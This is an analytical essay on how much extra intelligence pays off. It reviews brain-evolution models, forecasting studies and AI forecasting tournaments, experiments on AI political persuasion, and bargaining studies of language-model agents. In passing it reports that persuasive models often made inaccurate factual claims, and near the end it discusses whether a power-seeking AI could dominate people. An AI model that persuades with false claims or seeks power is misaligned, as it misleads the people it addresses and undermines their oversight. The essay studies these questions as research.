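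Gavrilets and Vose wanted to show that the social explanation was plausible, and didn't test it against others. González-Forero and Gardner tried to compare the explanations directly in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018). They modelled females who divide their energy between the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. A female with a larger brain can learn and remember more skills, which she uses to obtain more energy. Using published estimates of how much energy brain tissue uses, they calculated the growth pattern that evolution would favour under each mix of four kinds of challenge. They then looked for the mix that produced the brain and body size of a modern woman.

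| Challenge | Example | Share in the best fit | Effect when more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against nature, alone | Finding food | 60% | Larger brains |
| Against nature, with a partner | Finding food together | 30% | Smaller brains, since each can rely on the other's skills |
| Between groups | Two people outsmarting another two | 10% | Usually smaller brains, and smaller bodies |
| Between individuals | Outsmarting one rival | About 0% | Smaller bodies, with larger or smaller brains depending on how skill pays off |

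The percentages describe how often people faced each challenge, not how much each one caused the brain to grow. Cooperation has a 30% share in the best fit even though it makes brains smaller.

Arms races did occur in the model when groups often competed and their members also cooperated a good deal, but brain size then rose and fell in cycles, or collapsed. Rivals with large brains made energy so hard to obtain that growing a brain was no longer worthwhile. Females then gave up the race, as Anna might in the difference contest, and put their energy into reproducing early instead.

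### How far to trust the brain models

McElreath praised the method but noted that some results depend on details such as exactly how skill affects reproduction. The model also leaves out how culture develops, yet it produced a human-sized brain only when the returns to learning diminished slowly, and González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may be what slows the decline. A young person who can learn from a whole population's knowledge takes longer to run out of useful things to learn. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues developed a separate model in which culture drives the evolution of larger brains. If they are right, other people matter mainly as teachers, and competing with them isn't needed for larger brains to evolve.

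*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) extended the first model to follow evolution over time. Harder ecological challenges and slowly diminishing returns to learning again produced human-sized brains. In this version, natural selection acts directly on fertility, and larger brains evolve because the same genes affect brain size and fertility. That result partly follows from the model's assumptions, because fertility depends only on reproductive tissue and the chance of survival is held constant, so a larger brain can't directly improve survival.

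González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) are open about how well their model fits in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* The model has 26 parameters, 12 of them taken directly from measurements. They chose the shares of the challenges because they reproduced adult brain and body sizes, so the match in size isn't independent evidence for those shares. They know of few data on how early humans divided their time. The model also gives Neanderthals their full brain size much too early, and its brain sizes for *Homo habilis* swing implausibly between about 400 grams and almost a kilogram.

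The females in González-Forero and Gardner's model compete for energy but never for mates, so the result can't rule out the kind of race that Gavrilets and Vose simulated. Because males in that simulation gain nothing from understanding nature, it can't show that rivals mattered more than food.

Comparisons between living species tend to support ecological explanations of brain size over social ones. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that primates' brain size correlates with ecological factors, especially diet, but they also found some evidence for a link with social life. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* reports that the distance a primate species travels each day, a rough measure of how hard it is to find food, predicts the size of the whole brain better than population density does. The two predict the size of the frontal pole, a region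 at the very front of the brain, about equally well. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* extends the ecological result to octopuses and their relatives, which have large brains but little social life.

These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way, with large brains allowing animals to live in larger groups or eat more difficult foods. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, raise a different problem for the Machiavellian version. If group life mainly meant being exploited by cleverer neighbours, it is unclear why primates would live in close groups.

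The evidence doesn't support the claim that competition between minds was the main reason human brains grew, though it can't rule out a substantial role. The best support for the arms-race argument is still a simulation showing that such a race is possible.

### From brain growth to returns on intelligence

Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue that the returns to intelligence don't diminish sharply, so a machine that can improve itself could advance very quickly. He noted that our ancestors took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but only about 1.8 million to get from there to modern humans. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the later step should have taken far longer.

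His second argument starts from how the body divides its energy. Selection should move energy between organs until an extra unit helps as much in the brain as in the immune system. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with less tissue, and extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and leave more energy for other organs. Human brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so Yudkowsky infers that better brain design made additional tissue more valuable.

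He also used a standard result from genetics. A mutation that gives its carriers a reproductive advantage of *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to a whole population of *N*, which takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to 8,750 generations. So if the benefit of each improvement had fallen steeply, evolution would have almost stopped.

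These arguments are reasonable evidence against *very* steep diminishing returns. They can't establish much more, because a fourfold increase is only two doublings. Yudkowsky himself accepts that this is very little evidence about the shape of the curve. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, human-sized brains evolved even though the returns to learning were diminishing throughout, so growth in brain size doesn't show that returns were constant or rising.

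Reproductive success can also be a misleading measure of the value of thinking. In a contest for mates, a male who is slightly cleverer than his rivals may have many more children, even if he is barely better at solving any other problem. Yudkowsky concedes that this kind of sexual selection would weaken his inference. Evidence for an arms race in brain evolution would therefore count against his conclusion, while evidence that brains grew to solve ecological problems supports it. But if brains grew as a by-product of selection for fertility, as in González-Forero's later model, their growth would be little evidence either way about the value of intelligence.

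Some of the gains may also have been impossible to repeat. Language let each generation build on the knowledge of the last, and a species can gain that ability only once. Yudkowsky replies that people may have only barely gained it, since they can't copy a complete skill from one mind to another as machines might. That is possible, but human evolution can't show how much such copying would add.

Another objection is that intelligence might be extraordinarily hard to evolve. We would still find that it had evolved here, because nobody exists to notice the planets where it failed. Yudkowsky thinks this selection effect applies more to earlier steps in evolution than to the last one, from *Australopithecus* to humans. If a planet passes several very unlikely steps within a limited time, they should be spread fairly evenly over its history, and the few million years since *Australopithecus* are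 too short for one of those steps.

The most recent part of the record fits Yudkowsky's argument least well. *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) describes how brains have become smaller since the late Ice Age or the period after it, although researchers disagree about when and why. Gavrilets and Vose had suggested that brains might shrink once social success stopped leading to so many more children. Yudkowsky allows that the benefits of extra thinking may have levelled off recently, and that a smaller brain needn't be less able. But if people did keep the same abilities with less brain tissue, that is what his comparison with light bulbs predicts when returns have diminished sharply.

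## Forecasting lives, crowds and political events

Brain size is an indirect measure of the value of predicting other people. Researchers can test prediction more directly by giving forecasters data about people and comparing the forecasts with what happens. Most of these tests show how predictable social life is when nobody is trying to outguess the forecaster, because the people being studied never see the forecasts.

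Several of the studies score forecasts by

*R*² = 1 − (the forecaster's squared errors)/(the squared errors from always predicting the average),

with the errors added up over all cases. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and someone who predicts the average for everyone scores 0. A score of 0.19 helps less than it may seem to. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, so the typical error is still 90% as large as it would be without any model.

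### How children's lives turn out

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest based on a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned the children, their parents and their teachers, given the children tests and visited their homes. Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine.

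For half of the families, the teams also received six outcomes from when the child was 15, including school grades, material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict the same outcomes for other families, and 160 teams sent in valid entries. The best *R*² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes.

The organisers compared these entries with a simple statistical model that used only four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The winning entries were only somewhat better than this model, and many entries were worse. Thousands of extra variables and much more complicated methods therefore improved the predictions very little.

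The teams used a variety of methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, and combining them barely helped. This suggests that choosing better among the methods available in 2017 wouldn't have improved the predictions much. It is weaker evidence about methods not yet invented, because all the teams learned from the same few thousand families and could have missed the same patterns.

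A model with a low *R*² can still be useful. About 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*. Suppose a model could divide families into a tenth with a 20% risk of eviction and the rest with a 4.4% risk. Its *R*² would be only about 0.04, but a charity that could help one family in ten would reach over three times as many of those facing eviction by using the model as by choosing at random.

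Length of life seems even harder to predict from basic social data. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best combination of algorithms reached an *R*² of 0.013, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years.

### Errors that thinking can't remove

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the errors in such forecasts into two parts. Let *X* be everything the data record about a child, *Y* the child's later grades and *f*(*X*) the prediction. The average squared error is then

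E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y*|*X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y*|*X*])²].

The first term on the right, the irreducible error, measures how much outcomes vary among children who look identical in the data. The second, the learning error, measures how far the prediction is from the average outcome for those children. More cognitive capacity can reduce only the learning error. But "irreducible" has a weaker meaning here than it does for Narayanan and Kapoor, because better data could reduce the first term.

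The researchers interviewed 40 of the families to find out where the errors came from. They chose many whose children's grades, on a scale from 1 to 4, were much higher or lower than the best model predicted.

- Bella had a happy early childhood, but after the last survey used for the predictions her father died and her mother became depressed. Her grades fell and she dropped out of school.
- The model predicted 3.15 for Charles, who got 1.75. He had spent that term attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered once his mother stopped this.
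- Lola got 3.75 instead of the predicted 3.04. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning while her mother was in difficulties, and no survey question covered that kind of help.
- Hennessey told the survey she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. The two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. She got 1.25 instead of 2.71.

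People can explain almost any outcome in hindsight, so these stories don't prove what caused the errors. The main interviewer in each case didn't know the child's grades or the prediction, which makes the stories somewhat more trustworthy. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of missing questions that would have improved the predictions much overall.

Learning error is also likely to be large. Even if an expert could narrow the 12,942 variables down to 1,000 and consider only their individual and pairwise effects, a model would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from data on 2,121 children. Following more children would reduce the learning error but leave the irreducible error unchanged. Asking each child more questions would reduce the irreducible error but not the learning error, which might even increase because there would be more patterns to search through. Data and capacity are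 complements here, because a better reasoner could use questions that would only confuse a worse one.

### Cascades on Twitter

If too little data were the main problem, social media should be much easier to predict. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used 852 million tweets containing links to predict how many times other users would repost each one, using only information available before the tweet appeared.

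| Information used | *R*² |
|---|---|
| The tweet's content and the link's past success | Below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | Nearly 0.2 |
| The same facts plus the user's past success | 0.42 |
| The same, for tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

A model using only the user's past success, measured by their average number of reposts, predicted nearly as well as one using all the available information about the user and the tweet. The returns to adding detail therefore fell quickly, as they had in the Fragile Families Challenge.

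Martin and colleagues simulated posts spreading through a network of seven million users to see what perfect knowledge could achieve. Each user who received a post passed it to each neighbour with a fixed probability. The researchers could release the same post from the same user 1,000 times to measure how much the results varied by chance. When all posts were equally appealing and spread about as well as real tweets, a forecaster who knew everything except the chance events would reach an *R*² of about 0.93. When the posts' appeal varied by 15%, the *R*² fell to 0.60, probably because the more appealing posts had larger and more variable cascades.

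Small errors in estimating a post's appeal also made forecasts much less accurate. In one set of simulations, raising the typical error from 20% to 30% lowered *R*² from 0.8 to less than 0.6. The exact figures depend on a very simple model of how people share things, and *R*² heavily weights the few enormous cascades. Even so, the simulation shows how a forecaster could know a post's quality exactly and still badly misjudge its success.

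### One market, different hits

An experiment with real people supports this. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let 14,341 participants listen to unknown songs on a website and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without knowing what others had done. The rest were split among separate copies of the market and could see how often earlier participants in their own copy had downloaded each song. Every copy started with the same songs and no downloads, yet different songs became hits in different copies.

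Stronger social influence made success more unequal and less predictable. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly. A talent scout with perfect taste could therefore rule out some failures but couldn't tell which of several good songs would win.

Someone who can change what people see may do better than someone who only predicts. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers reversed the real popularity ranking of songs and showed the false figures to new participants. Most songs then became more or less popular in line with those figures, though the market as a whole didn't simply follow the reversed ranking.

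Many forecasts of online success are much more accurate than those of Martin and colleagues because they start after a post has already begun to spread. Early success attracts more success, so a post's first few hours help a lot in predicting how well it will do. Such a forecast can help decide where to spend an advertising budget, but it comes too late to help anyone decide what to create.

### How much of the predictable part a theory captures

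An *R*² of 0.48 may be poor if the best possible score is 0.93 but good if the best possible is 0.60. The economists Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a measure that makes this comparison. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) gives the definition as

completeness = (*e*<sub>naive</sub> − *e*<sub>model</sub>)/(*e*<sub>naive</sub> − *e*<sub>best</sub>).

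Here *e*<sub>naive</sub> is the average error of a simple baseline, *e*<sub>model</sub> is the theory's error, and *e*<sub>best</sub> is the error of the best possible rule that uses the same information.

In a made-up example, people choose one of three moves in each of many games. Random guessing is wrong about 67% of the choices, a theory of strategic reasoning is wrong about 45%, and the best possible rule is wrong about 40% because people facing the same game don't all choose alike. The theory removes 22 of the 27 percentage points of error that the best rule would remove, so its completeness is 81%. It is still wrong nearly half the time, but a better theory using the same information could remove only five more percentage points.

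When the baseline prediction is the average and the errors are squared, completeness is the model's *R*² divided by the best possible *R*². If the Twitter simulations were accurate, the best model would be 52% complete when posts were equally appealing and 80% complete when their appeal varied by 15%. For children's grades, the best entry would be 95% complete if the best possible *R*² from the survey were 0.2, but 38% complete if it were 0.5. The best possible *R*² is hard to estimate because almost every child has a unique combination of answers, so there is no group of children with identical answers to average over.

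Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by putting many people in the same situation. In one task, people state the sure amount of money they consider worth as much as a gamble with two possible prizes. Prospect theory, a standard model of how people judge risks, has high completeness on this task, according to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025). When a theory is this complete, a better algorithm can improve predictions only a little unless researchers give it new information.

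A theory can have high completeness without explaining much. The same paper notes that machine-learning algorithms usually achieve high completeness because they are flexible enough to fit almost any pattern. Researchers therefore also measure restrictiveness, which *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes as a test of how well a model can fit artificial data. If a theory fits people's real choices well but fits artificial data badly, it has captured something specific about people.

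*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) makes the test harder by counting all the predictions a theory allows, not only those of its best-fitting version. A theory with many badly fitting versions therefore scores lower. This is closer to a forecaster's situation, since she must choose a version before seeing the outcome.

The same theory's completeness score can also change with the data or the information available to the model, as *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) points out. A theory that is 100% complete predicts people as well as possible from one set of information about them, but someone who learns something else about them may still predict them better.

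### Scoring forecasts of political events

Political forecasters used to face few tests of this kind. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected experts disagreed fundamentally about where the cold war was heading (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He went on to study forecasting through tournaments, in which people give probabilities for events that will clearly either happen or not. People with exceptional records became known as superforecasters.

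A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can't improve her expected score by stating any other number.

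Forecasts are usually less accurate the further away the event is. Suppose a candidate leads by four points, and the lead drifts at random by about √n points over n weeks. The table shows the best possible forecast.

| Weeks until the vote | Chance that the leader wins | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 16 | 84% | 0.13 |
| 64 | 69% | 0.21 |

Uncertainty grows more slowly here than in a chaotic system, but after a little over a year the forecast is not much better than a coin toss. A more capable forecaster could improve these scores only by predicting some of the drift, for example by working out how voters will react to the government's planned budget.

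### AI forecasters in 2026

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its dataset questions are about how published statistics will change, and its market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or publish their forecasts. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. Well-calibrated forecasters would get these scores if they were always 89% and 91% sure, respectively. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year and would match superforecasters in late 2026 if that continued.

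In July 2026, slightly earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

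Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. In April, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) pointed out that superforecasters still led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions, which depend less on looking up past data. By July, Cassi's system ranked above them on those questions too. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises a more lasting objection, that the superforecasters' results come from a single round in 2024. The AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. One respondent in the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also observed that if enough systems enter, one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

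The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids most of these problems because ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the bots. The table shows the average score of a team of the best bots against the team of professionals, where zero means they did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score | Statistically clear win for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
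| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Wilson (2026) reported the summer results in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* and also ranked individuals. Professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus contest that summer, as of late August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

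The bots improved greatly between mid-2025 and spring 2026 but hardly at all between spring and summer. The data are too imprecise to show whether progress has slowed. The spring result came from 99 questions and had a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Metaculus would need about 1,300 questions to reduce the margin to one point.

Adding more forecasters soon stops helping. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined them. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best.

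### Forecasting beyond what the market knows

On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, so a system can do well by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 AI and human forecasters and found none that reliably beat the price after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 could pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price.

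A forecast that is no more accurate than the market price can still add information to it, if averaging the two gives a better forecast than the price alone. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) found that, across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, leading language models added almost no information and larger models added no more than smaller ones. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, but that figure comes from a single round, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

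If these results hold, some of the AI systems' progress on market questions consists of catching up with what traders already know. That helps someone who has no market to consult, but it brings little profit to someone betting against the market, because the other traders have already used most of the available information.

Decisions also require conditional forecasts. A government considering a new policy needs to know what will happen if it adopts the policy and what will happen if it doesn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions when researchers tested them about a year earlier. Experts expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

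A conditional forecast can be correct without showing that the condition causes the outcome. If a weak economy makes voters more likely to elect the opposition, an opposition victory will predict a weak economy without causing it. Researchers are testing whether AI systems can distinguish prediction from causation using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which the researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

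### Are these ceilings for intelligence?

These results come from particular data and methods, so none of them directly shows what a much more intelligent forecaster could do. Sotala made this point about the limits of prediction in general, and the tournaments support it for machines. In mid-2025 the bots were clearly worse than the professionals, but less than a year later they were about level, so the earlier gap had come from the bots' methods and not from how predictable the events were.

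Bots that match human forecasters don't show whether AI can do better than people. The results are still consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully beat trained forecasters on geopolitical events. That prediction would become more plausible if the bots' scores stayed near zero for several more seasons while the same models kept improving at other tasks. If the scores kept rising, that would show that people were never close to the limit of how well these events can be predicted.

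Alexander notes that human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, and it did. One such surprise proves little, since an event with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but a better forecaster could learn from errors that keep going in the same direction.

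New methods can also get more out of old data. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models used essays by British pupils born in 1958 to predict the pupils' cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. Anyone estimating the limits of prediction before such models existed might have treated much of the information in those essays as noise.

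The objection is weaker for errors that come from missing data. A more capable researcher might have thought to ask about Lola's neighbour, but would still have had to collect the answers from thousands of families. In the music market, someone who knew each listener's taste and order of arrival might have predicted which songs would become popular, but no scout has that information before a song comes out.

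Bella's records from age nine probably didn't show that her father would die. But her school could notice when her grades began to fall and offer help without having predicted anything.

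## Persuading, bargaining and leading

Greater cognitive capacity could help someone persuade, bargain with or lead people even where it hardly improves forecasts about them. Researchers can test this unusually directly with language models, by giving models of very different sizes the same task and measuring what each achieves.

### Model size and political messages

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 24 language models wrote short arguments about ten American political issues. The smallest model had 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers assumed to have 300 billion. The 25,982 American adults in the experiment read a message by one of the models, a message by a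 person, or nothing, and then gave their opinion on the issue.

In one experiment, a message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 2.9 points, so the gain from each extra parameter shrank as models grew. Returns may fall even faster, because a curve that levels off fitted the data slightly better than a steady gain per tenfold increase. The curve that levels off implies that a model with 30 trillion parameters would gain only 1.25 points over one with 300 billion, while the steady gain implies nearly six. By some measures the two fit almost equally well, so the experiment doesn't establish how persuasive a much larger model would be.

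The benefit of model size may have levelled off because much of it came from models becoming able to do the task at all. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether each message was legible, on topic and on the right side of the argument. Models that often failed these checks persuaded nobody, and the largest models already had perfect scores.

Conversations leave more room for improvement. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue by text with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The table compares the effect of model size with that of other ways to make a model more persuasive.

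| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A hundred times the computing power in training | 3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |
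| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a single message | 2.9 |

The gain of 1.6 points isn't directly comparable to the 2.9 in the first experiment because the units differ. Developers usually train bigger models on more text, so ten times the parameters can require much more than ten times the computing power.

Better training and prompting could easily matter more than a model's size. GPT-4.5 probably took over five times as much computing power to train as GPT-4o, yet the newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of several possible replies would change the listener's opinion most, and used it to choose among them. This made a model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, which had taken roughly 50 times as much computing power to train. Better methods also added a great deal to what size alone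 could achieve in predicting protein structures.

Information about the listener helped least, which suggests that the models didn't persuade people by working out what would move each one. They were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, although the claims were often wrong. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

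### Newer models and expert persuaders

Some of these results have not carried over to newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. Telling a model to use information made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect almost in half, from 20 to 11 points. Conversations that relied heavily on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but those that urged the listener to do something, such as sign a petition, were associated with larger changes of opinion.

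In the first of Chen and colleagues' two experiments, chatbots raised the share of supporters on immigration by 20 points, while a short campaign video by a human advocate raised it by 14. An earlier experiment with an older model had found no such difference. The researchers conclude that gains in general capability have made models more persuasive, but their ranking of the models doesn't fit this conclusion well. Grok 4 did well on a broad exam of expert knowledge but was the least persuasive model overall in both experiments. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), by contrast, reports that more capable models were clearly more persuasive across nine controversial topics. Newer models differ in size, training and style, so neither result isolates the effect of capability.

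Comparing AI with skilled people gives a better idea of where its advantage comes from. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much different persuaders moved opinion on British political issues, relative to a chat about a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Change in opinion, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
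| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters helped to choose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for a £1,000 prize. In the coaching, 43 of them could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. The highest estimate for any individual human persuader was 9.9 points.

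The AI wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters and made only about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Tripling the number of claims was associated with a gain of about four points. Persuasion generally rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each extra claim helped, but less than the one before.

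The AI could also change what people did. It persuaded listeners to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity persuaded them to give an extra 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their opinions again five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

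These experiments probably overstate what a persuader could achieve elsewhere, since the listeners were paid participants who talked for about 14 minutes. Each listener also heard from only one persuader, whereas voters in an election would hear from both sides. If both campaigns used the same AI, much of the effect might cancel out.

### Bargaining between unequal models

Once a buyer and a seller both want a deal, haggling over the price is zero-sum. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell simulated cars, houses and electronic devices based on real products. Each seller knew what the product had cost, and each buyer had a budget.

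When DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, played both buyer and seller, the average discount was 6.1% of the retail price. Three weaker models buying from it got discounts of only 3.0–5.1%, so they paid 1–2% more. When they sold to it, they gave discounts of 11–17%, which lowered their revenue by 7–14%. The effect on profit can be much larger. If a product with a retail price of 100 costs the seller 80, a 6.1% discount leaves a profit of 13.9, while the 17.4% discount that GPT-3.5 gave leaves 2.6.

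In one model family that ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models also got better deals in both roles. Strong models made fewer blunders than weak ones. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three weaker models, agreed to pay more than its budget in 12% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1 did so in fewer than 2%. But bargaining harder wasn't always more profitable. OpenAI's o3 was the best at holding out for a good price, but it closed relatively few deals, and GPT-4.1 made the most total profit.

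The seller's capacity mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer's model altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, but with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) analyzed 1,049 games in which one agent asked for something another held, and concluded that the agent receiving the request decides the outcome. These results suggest that a capable model may be more useful for protecting what someone already has than for getting something new.

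The two roles were more equal in a market with real goods. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees each received $100 and told an AI agent what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated without further human involvement. Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone, and in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

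For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large in a market with a median price of $12. The estimates may be too high, because they cover only completed sales and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities. In markets that mixed the two models, people also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them.

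If a buyer and a seller both switched from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects would almost cancel out, and the price would rise by about 23 cents. Each has a good reason to upgrade, particularly if the other does, but they gain little from upgrading together unless better agents also find trades that would otherwise not happen. Anthropic's totals don't clearly show any extra trade. The market whose trades people carried out used only Opus and produced 186 deals, while the other three, including both mixed markets, averaged about 199. The extra deals that Opus users made in the mixed markets may therefore be ones that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

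People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku. That split could easily be chance, but a real preference could also go undetected in a group this small. A loss of two or three dollars would be hard to notice without knowing what a better agent would have achieved. People in a market like this may therefore not realize when they need a better agent.

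In Project Deal, a better model mattered more than instructions to bargain aggressively, which made no clear difference to prices or sales. Understanding the other side doesn't guarantee a better deal either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side wanted. These agents represented the preferences accurately early in their reasoning but didn't reliably gain from knowing them. They often gave the other side what it valued without asking for enough in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement. An agent with this weakness would benefit more from learning to use its predictions than from making them more accurate.

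### Are the cleverest people the best leaders?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue from the example of human leaders that intelligence has diminishing returns in long-term planning. They reason that if human information processing were still far below the point of diminishing returns, people who were much better at it than average would have a distinct advantage as chief executives and political leaders, and they don't see one. By the figures they cite, chief executives are only about one standard deviation above average in ability, roughly the top sixth of the population. Barak and Edelman would expect scientists and mathematicians to score higher, even though executives make more far-reaching decisions. They infer that a power-seeking AI that planned no better than people over the long term would compete with many human rivals rather than simply dominate them.

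Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, studied nearly all the male chief executives of Swedish companies, using measurements of their cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height at age 18. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% of the population on the three traits combined. Compared with people in other highly skilled professions, chief executives stood out most in non-cognitive ability. In an earlier version, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2014) reported that these executives were in the top 0.2% for pay, and that the traits explained less than a quarter of the difference between their pay and everyone else's.

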